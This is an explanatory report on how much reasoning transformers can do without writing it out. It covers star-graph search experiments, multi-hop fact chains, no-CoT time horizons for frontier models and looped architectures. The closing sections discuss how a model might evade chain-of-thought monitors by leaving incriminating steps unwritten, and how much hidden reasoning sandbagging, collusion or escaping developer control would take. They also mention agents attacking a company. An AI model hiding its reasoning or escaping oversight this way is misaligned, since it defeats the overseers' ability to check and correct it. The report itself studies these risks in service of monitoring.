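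With five branches and a depth of four, where the model fails, the ratio is 0.20, the same as if the model attended equally to every edge. At a depth of three, where the model succeeds, the ratio is well above the equal-attention value for three, four and five branches. With two branches, it stays near the equal-attention value of 0.50 even though the model solves the task. The researchers attribute this to the elimination shortcut.

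A high ratio is weak evidence about direction, because a network that merged paths could also produce one by finding the correct branch at other token positions and then attending to it from the last one. Attention maps of individual layers are more informative because they show the order of the steps. With four or five branches, the lower layers attend to the goal and successively higher layers attend to edges closer to the centre, as backward tracing predicts.

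But attention weights show only which positions the model reads from, not whether that information affects the answer. Xu and colleagues didn't test this by replacing activations, so their account of this network is less well supported than the one for the tree network, where swapping in an equivalent intermediate node didn't change the answer. Their account also covers only three-edge branches in a small model, so it can't show how GPT-4o or the Qwen models search.

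#### Errors on the right branch

The evidence for the larger models comes from their mistakes. Suppose the branch 0–9–1–5 continues to a fifth node, 12, which is now the goal. A model that goes back only two edges from 12 will answer 1, which is on the right branch, instead of the correct answer, 9.

Xu and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they tested the trained language models on graphs deeper than the models could handle. In Qwen 2.5 7B, these made up 95% of all errors. Versions of the models that had failed to learn a search never made them and instead named a neighbour of the centre. This explains why some models scored well below chance on deep graphs. A model that guesses among the centre's neighbours is sometimes right, but a backward search that stops early returns a node that can't be the answer.

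These errors are better evidence of search direction than the attention ratio is. A forward search that ran out of steps wouldn't yet have identified the branch that led to the goal, so its mistakes should be spread across all the branches. But the errors don't establish the mechanism, because a network that compared stored distances might also choose a node on the right branch but too close to the goal.

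Qwen 2.5 7B trained only on branches of three edges and didn't beat chance at four, so it may have learned to always go back exactly two edges, which is simpler than a general search. The models trained on four or five edges must have learned something more flexible, since they solved shorter graphs almost perfectly and could handle some longer ones. On-path errors were less common in the more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models learn several strategies at once, but didn't test this.

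### Letting the model write its steps

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the backward path before answering. For the original example, the model would write 5, 1, 9, where 9 is the answer. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates, even with branches of 20 edges, and reached a skill of 0.99 or 1.00. The small transformer also solved most 20-edge graphs but failed with ten branches.

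The researchers conclude that the task is easy and that the difficulty lies in discovering the strategy. The task is clearly easy, but the experiment can't show by itself whether discovery or execution was the obstacle, because it changes two things at once. The written path teaches the model each step and also gives it a separate forward pass for each lookup. A model that could discover a 20-step search but not fit it into one pass would improve just as much.

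Yang and colleagues, whose proof about trees appeared earlier, show why written steps make so little demand on the network. To trace a path from goal to root, their one-layer transformer needs only one attention head. Each edge is a single vector made up of an embedding (a list of numbers that stands for a node) for the parent and another for the child. At each step, attention compares the node reached so far with the child in every edge, then copies out the best match, whose parent is the next node. Training adjusts a matrix *B* that sets the scores for these comparisons. If the columns of *A* are the embeddings of all *S* possible nodes, the search works when

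$$A^{\top} B A = \alpha I_S$$

with a large α. Here *I*<sub>*S*</sub> is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A node then scores α when compared with itself and 0 when compared with any other node. Take a tree with 15 edges, which takes up 17 positions including the two for the root and the goal. With α = 10, the first step puts

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 16} \approx 99.9\%$$

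of its attention on the correct edge. As α grows, the output approaches the exact path.

The same lookup works at every step, so a longer path needs more written tokens but no additional mechanisms. The proof that gradient descent finds this solution also relies on training targets that include every step of the path. It therefore explains why models easily learn searches that are written out, but doesn't show that they could learn the same search when trained on the answer alone.

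#### Compressing the written steps

A better way to separate discovering a search from carrying it out is to train the model to write out the steps, then remove them gradually. Xu and colleagues did this with the small transformer, using a method called implicit chain of thought (ICoT). They first trained it on the full sequence 5, 1, 9, then on 1, 9, and finally on 9 alone. By the last stage, the model had to do the earlier lookups inside its activations.

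With two branches, the model then solved graphs up to six edges deep with a skill of 0.99 or 1.00, but at seven edges it got nothing right, a skill of −1.00. Without this training, it had failed at four edges. The same architecture could therefore represent a deeper search than the model had learned from final-answer training.

The method did not help on graphs with more than two branches. With three, four or five branches, the model still solved graphs of three edges but failed at four, and with ten branches it failed even at three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, but the training method could also be the cause. The success is harder to interpret because it comes only from graphs with two branches, where the model can use elimination.

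### Changing what the model predicts

Other researchers have kept the whole path as the answer and changed the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the failure of ordinary next-token training on star graphs and found that multi-token prediction succeeded. It also did better than next-token training on Countdown and on Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem.

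The study concluded that making the Clever Hans cheat less useful is only part of the reason it helps. The test used a new task that extends the two-branch star into a binary tree.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state. The paper tested it on graphs with two branches of nine edges, five branches of four, and seven branches of six, keeping the original limit of 200,000 training graphs. This method was the only one compared that succeeded on all three. Multi-token prediction did not, so whether it works seems to depend on the graphs or the training setup.

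A graph with seven branches of six edges each is deeper than any that the models in *The Depth Ceiling* learned to solve from the final answer, and a model can't easily solve it by elimination. This suggests that the ceiling comes from a particular way of training, not from transformers in general. Xu and colleagues set alternative training methods aside because most current frontier models learn from ordinary next-token prediction or written reasoning. That is a fair reason when considering what today's models are likely to have learned, but it matters less for what future models might learn, since a developer could adopt a different objective.

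### How firm is the ceiling?

GPT-5.4 has the highest reported ceiling of the models that Xu and colleagues tested without training them on the task. Its figure can't be compared directly with those in the table because OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning for this model, so the researchers could only prompt it. Without examples, it beat chance up to five edges. With three solved examples of the same shape in the prompt, they report that it reached seven and failed at eight. The other language models they tested both ways got at least as deep with training as with examples, so they treat seven as a lower limit on what GPT-5.4 could discover.

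The criterion for reaching a depth is lenient, because a model only has to beat chance at one of the five branch counts. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26 correct answers are enough, while guessing would get about 10. This leniency makes little difference for the trained models, which mostly scored close to 1 or 0, but it matters much more for GPT-5.4, whose skill falls gradually. With examples, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at four edges, but its average skill was 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. The depth it can handle reliably is therefore closer to four than seven.

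The criterion is strict in another respect. The researchers counted a result only if guessing would do as well no more than once in 100,000 tests, and the test sets for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had only 100 graphs per setting. Without examples, GPT-5.4 answered 25 of the six-edge graphs with ten branches correctly, a skill of 0.17 and one answer short of the threshold. Its skill at that depth was above zero for all five branch counts. The reported limit of five therefore seems too low if it is meant to mark where all signs of planning end, and a larger test set would probably have raised it to six.

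The ceiling for GPT-4o is also uncertain because each version was trained on only 100 graphs. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model to search from scratch, so training may mostly have brought out abilities it already had. Xu and colleagues chose the number partly because of cost. They acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling but doubt it would, because the failures are abrupt and more data didn't overcome the limits of the open models.

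The results at five edges give some reason to doubt that. GPT-4o learned the task with two, three, five and ten branches, but not with four. Qwen 3 32B learned it with four and five branches, but not with two, three or ten. Neither pattern tracks difficulty, so success near the ceiling may depend partly on luck in each training run. If so, repeating the six-edge runs many times might produce an occasional success, and the apparent ceiling would be the depth at which models rarely discover a solution.

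It's also unclear how well results on star graphs generalize to other tasks. A programming problem or a proof usually has cues near the start that star graphs lack, and a model could use them to choose a good next step without searching as far. Xu and colleagues argue that star graphs are the cleanest case, and that failure on them is informative because each extra edge only requires repeating the same lookup. But the lack of cues also makes the training signal unusually poor, and training on real tasks might reward a partly correct plan.

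Training on a single depth is artificial because ordinary training data contains easy problems as well as hard ones. It tests whether a model can discover how to search without easier problems to build on. Small networks trained on mixed depths have searched a dozen or more steps ahead. The version of GPT-5.4 in these tests dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the reported ceilings aren't a current limit for frontier models.

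Xu and colleagues see the ceiling as support for monitoring written reasoning, but whether it is depends on what large models can learn from realistic data. A more direct test would train a model such as GPT-4o on star graphs of two to eight edges, again with only the first node as the answer, and then test it on deeper graphs. If it reached 15 or 20 edges, the current ceiling would mostly be due to the choice of training graphs. If it still failed at eight or nine, the model would more likely be limited by how many steps it can carry out.

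## What frontier models manage without written reasoning

The star-graph tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra answers much harder questions than earlier models when it can't write out any reasoning. Outside testers have measured this with mathematics problems, puzzles and questions that require linking several facts. Few of those tasks require working back from a goal, so the results are better evidence of how much Astra can do in one pass than of whether it reasons forward or backward.

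### Adding links to a question

The most direct evidence on serial steps is an informal test that Subramani posted on the forum LessWrong. He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 540 samples per model. He instructed the models not to reason and to start with the final answer, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

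One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An international airport is named after the inventor. The shortest version of the question names the city the airport serves, and each longer version replaces a name with a description. Subramani withheld the answers to keep them out of training data, so the table omits the names too. In the table, finding the inventor, counting the letters and finding the element each count as one lookup.

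| How the prompt identifies the city | Lookups | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the national capital farthest downstream on a named river | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but the river is the longest one through a second, named city | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but the second city is the birthplace of a named physicist | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

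The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is too large for that. Guessing may account for most of the 20%. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that picked one of the seven matching elements at random would be right about 14% of the time.

A shortcut could also help with the shorter versions. Few airports are named after inventors, so Astra might guess the inventor without working out the city. But the extra descriptions clearly matter, and they shouldn't matter much if Astra relied on that guess. Asking the question with the city left out, as Biran and colleagues did with their two-hop questions, would show how much the guess contributes.

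Accuracy depends on more than the number of lookups. Another question asks for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a certain grain. The shorter version identifies the grain by a drink made from it. The longer version identifies the drink by its country and the country by its flag. Astra answered both versions correctly every time, while Sol scored 0% on the shorter one and 5% on the longer one. The longer version has about as many links as the element questions that Astra often got wrong, but its facts are better known.

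Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He warns that the hop labels on his charts may be off by one. The test also has no error bars, and running one question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it would answer similar ones.

Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because the starting name comes near the end, as in Yao and colleagues' questions, and the model has to do nearly all the lookups after reading it. Their small models needed only about one layer per hop, and a frontier model has far more than six layers. If Astra can't manage six hops without written reasoning, then each hop probably takes many layers, or some facts become available only after the layers that need them.

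### Measuring hidden reasoning in minutes

Another approach is to estimate how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. They used prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in text.

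They had human solution times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *a* is negative because longer tasks are harder. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* = 0.5. It is about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Across all 14 models, it has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The horizon for software tasks has doubled about twice as fast when models can reason in text.

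As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can solve questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days.

#### Why Astra has no clear horizon

If the trend had continued, the horizon would have reached about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. A follow-up on 37 of the benchmarks suggests that Astra may already be at the level projected for 2030, with a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate depends heavily on an assumption about tasks that nobody has run.

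Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so its fitted success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. With *a* = −0.276, making a task ten times longer only roughly halves the odds of success. The fitted rate falls from 80% at one minute to 50% at two and a half hours, and small changes in the data move the 50% point by hours. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This gave a horizon of about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the median estimate rises to over an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly vary lowers the estimate to about nine minutes.

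The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump on competition mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, but noted that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

#### Why minutes aren't steps

A horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean Astra can do half an hour of human thought in sequence. A person multiplying two long numbers spends minutes working through digits that a network can largely process in parallel. A chain of six facts takes a well-informed person much less time, but each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could answer any of his fact questions in under two minutes, including those Astra often gets wrong.

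The results on individual benchmarks also vary far too much for a single horizon to describe them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 accuracy | Astra accuracy | Astra's 50% horizon on that benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups, up to ten links | 63% | 100% | Beyond the range of the test |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
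| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra got a perfect score on ten-link chains but failed on six remembered facts. These results would be consistent if the ten-link benchmark supplies all the links in the prompt, where a transformer can merge them in parallel.

Tower of London is the closest of these tasks to the planning problems in earlier sections. The player moves balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement, so the right first move depends on a goal several moves away. Astra is much better at it than GPT-5.5, but its horizon on this task is among the shortest in the suite. This suggests that goal-directed search is still one of the harder things to do in one pass. The score doesn't show whether Astra works back from the target, searches forward or recognises familiar positions.

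Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. These tokens add workspace but hardly any depth, so some of Astra's failures on these problems must come from too little workspace rather than too little depth.

### Why Astra does better

Subramani first suspected contamination, meaning that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. He changed his mind after Astra answered questions he had just made up. Ward and colleagues also don't release their datasets publicly. In the follow-up, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Contamination could still have inflated the mathematics result, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern well.

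Astra might also have reasoned in text that OpenAI's interface didn't report. Outsiders can't rule this out because they depend on OpenAI's own count of reasoning tokens. According to the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, so testers have to ask the model not to reason and then check the count. But the pattern of errors makes hidden text unlikely. Even a short written chain should have made the element questions easy for Astra, and it got the longest one wrong 80% of the time.

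OpenAI attributes Astra's reduced monitorability to its greater general capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, who says the cause is "a jump in intelligence" and not the model's architecture. It also quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who says that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

Subramani doesn't consider this an explanation, because something specific must let the model retrieve and combine more facts in one pass. Astra is also well above the trend, according to the essay. Its author would have expected general progress to produce a horizon of five to nine minutes on AISI's test.

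The studies of fact chains suggest how better training could have this effect without more layers. Models often fail because they identify a bridge entity too late, or represent it in a form that the next lookup can't use. A model that recognised entities in earlier layers, or learned representations that work as both output and input, could fit more hops into the same number of layers. No published experiment shows that this happened in Astra, but the possibility means that "greater ability" and "a specific mechanism" are compatible explanations.

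### What is known about Astra's architecture

Looping is the other candidate, and the public evidence for it is mostly second-hand. The Information reported that Astra uses a looped design, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, adds that Pachocki and several colleagues objected to the coverage and said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their reported response amounts to an acknowledgement that Astra loops.

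Pachocki said in a published statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he didn't mention looping. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, considers looping highly likely but points out that the statement would also be true of a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many loops Astra uses. Another LessWrong essay, *How concerned should we be* (2026), guesses three or four.

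Raschka describes a modest looped design in the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B. It sends each token through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, for 44 layer operations in all. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 new layers would, but adds no weights. The model's developers found that a third pass brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable.

#### Could two or three loops make such a difference?

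Subramani suspects that looping helps with hidden reasoning far more than its effect on depth would suggest, because it gives the model a second chance to retrieve facts and passes on whole vectors instead of single tokens. If he is right, limiting only depth is less reassuring than Pachocki's statement implies.

Some evidence fits this idea. Raschka summarises experiments in which looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. In another looped model, scores on a test of everyday reasoning stopped improving after about eight loops, while scores on mathematics and coding tests kept improving with more. These experiments didn't measure how well models chain remembered facts, the task to which Subramani's argument applies most directly.

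Raschka thinks better training methods and data account for most of Astra's improvement. He cites a comparison in which looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training computation than ordinary ones to reach the same prediction error. That advantage is small, but a large gain on long chains could barely change the average error over all text. OpenAI could separate the effect of looping from that of training methods and data by training a looped and an ordinary model of equal depth on the same data, then testing both on Subramani's questions.

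### What a network learns to do with extra latent steps

If looping or another form of hidden recurrence gives models more serial steps, we still need to know how they use them. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on a path-finding task. Each prompt gives the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate endpoints, and the model must pick the endpoint that can be reached from the starting node.

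They compared five versions of the same network:

- One answers directly.
- One writes out the path first.
- One gets six blank "pause" tokens before it answers.
- Two "think" for six steps by feeding their final vector back in as the next input. One of these can look back at the prompt when it answers, and the other, the bottleneck version, can use only the six vectors.

In the last two, the recurrence runs from one position to the next, so they aren't looped transformers. Like looping, however, it lets results from late layers reach early layers without passing through text.

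All five versions trained on the same 400,000 problems, with paths of three to six edges. Most did well on new problems of that size, though the direct version was somewhat behind. On paths of seven to twelve edges, the two latent versions did best and the one that wrote out its path did worst. The other three had partly learned shortcuts. For example, correct endpoints tended to have fewer incoming edges in the training graphs. When Cheng and Zhang redirected a few edges to reverse this difference, accuracy changed a lot for the direct and pause-token versions but much less for the latent ones.

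#### A forward search

The bottleneck version seems to search forward from the start. To test this, the researchers made pairs of graphs that were identical except for two swapped edges, which changed the correct endpoint. They then copied one of the six vectors from the second graph's run into the first's. If the network expands outward from the start, a swap near the start should show up in the early vectors, and a swap farther away only in later ones. They found this pattern clearly in the bottleneck version, less clearly in the other latent version and not at all with pause tokens.

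Eight of the network's 20 attention heads and MLPs were enough to reproduce its choice of endpoint about 91% of the time. One head uses an edge's source as the key and its destination as the value, so it finds the edges that leave the nodes reached so far and retrieves their destinations. The deduction heads in the tree network do the reverse. The same head works at every latent step, so the network doesn't have to learn the lookup again for each layer. Six steps can handle up to 12 edges, so a single step must sometimes cover more than one.

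Cheng and Zhang also looked for a backward search starting from both endpoints and found no clear sign of one. This is surprising because tracing backward should have been easier on the longer test graphs, where side branches appear to lead away from the main paths, so each node on a path has only one way back. But the network learned its method on the shorter graphs, which were generated differently, and may have kept using it on the longer ones.

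The best available evidence suggests that extra latent steps can lead a network to learn a reusable search, which the models trained on star graphs mostly failed to do. But the search runs forward, and the endpoints matter when the network compares them with what it has reached. We can't assume the same of Astra, because the networks are tiny and had one task, and Cheng and Zhang leave looped transformers to future work. They also note that other researchers have found similar search-like patterns in models without recurrence, and that these patterns don't always affect the answer.

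### Reading the chain of thought

Many safety researchers have relied on the argument that hard reasoning must appear in a model's chain of thought because a model can't do it in a single forward pass. Without written reasoning, Astra answers most of the time some questions that Sol almost never answered. This doesn't refute the argument, but it raises how hard reasoning must be before a model has to write it out.

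OpenAI accepts that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It had earlier found that its reasoning models struggled to control what their chains of thought revealed, and concluded that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk. In AISI's tests, Astra followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that this control, together with the ability to reason in a single pass, could let Astra evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra does so.

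OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The tests included mathematics problems that take Astra at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and Astra failed to solve them unnoticed.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the conclusion because a model could write out the harmless parts of a plan and leave only the incriminating step unwritten. A task that needs a long chain of thought may therefore not need a long chain of suspicious thoughts. This seems right, so the longest chain a model can complete in one pass doesn't limit the size of a project it could hide. But the strategy works only if each hidden part is short and the written parts look innocent by themselves. A monitor that also sees the model's actions has more evidence, and according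 to Korbak, such monitors still work reliably.

#### How much is enough?

Whether the new boundary matters depends on how much hidden reasoning a harmful act requires, and the estimates are mostly intuition. Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes' worth of hidden reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to notice a test, but probably not to plan a long-term deception or collude with other copies of itself. They expected 25 minutes' worth to enable much more subversion. Subramani guesses that deliberately doing badly on a test takes up to three hops in simple cases. Avoiding detection while doing so, or escaping a developer's control, would take many more by the same guess.

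Neither unit fits the problem well. Deciding what to conceal differs from following a chain of facts because it may involve weighing many considerations at once, which a transformer does comparatively easily. Measuring hidden planning directly would be more informative, using tasks in which the goal changes and the model must alter its next step without writing anything.

#### The dispute over looping

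Critics of OpenAI are more worried about where looping might lead than about Astra itself. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says the reported architecture may be the worst development for AI safety so far. His main reason is that the natural next step is to scale it up until models reason almost entirely in their activations. He and others who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

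*How concerned should we be* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. However, a developer can raise the number of loops after training. One experimental model rarely ran 64 loops in training but could use that many effectively afterward. But the larger looped models that researchers have described mostly use two to four loops, so very deep looping may not be worth the extra compute. A reader of the essay also reports that in one of these models, the output after each loop is already a valid token, and is the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens that change, but these would give it only single words to read, which is much less than a written argument.

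Pachocki's limit on depth may also cover less than it seems to. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) points out that the limit depends on which stored activations each loop can read. Normally the first loop on a new token reads only what first loops computed at earlier tokens, but some designs save memory by sharing stored activations between loops. If the first loop on token 50 could read the last loop's results from token 49, it could continue where that token's computation ended. Over a thousand tokens, the hidden chain could run through a thousand passes without any increase in the depth for each token. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing activations this way and found that it made the model worse. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Astra does it.

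Outsiders can't settle these questions without more information from developers. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly publish externally verified figures on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, including opaque serial depth. The two sides are closer on this than their September exchange suggests. People from both had signed a July 2025 position paper that called the ability to monitor chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety (TNW, 2026). Pachocki still describes preserving that ability as a core goal, but he expects it to weaken for reasons that don't depend on architecture. If he is right, limiting loops will not be enough to keep hard reasoning visible.
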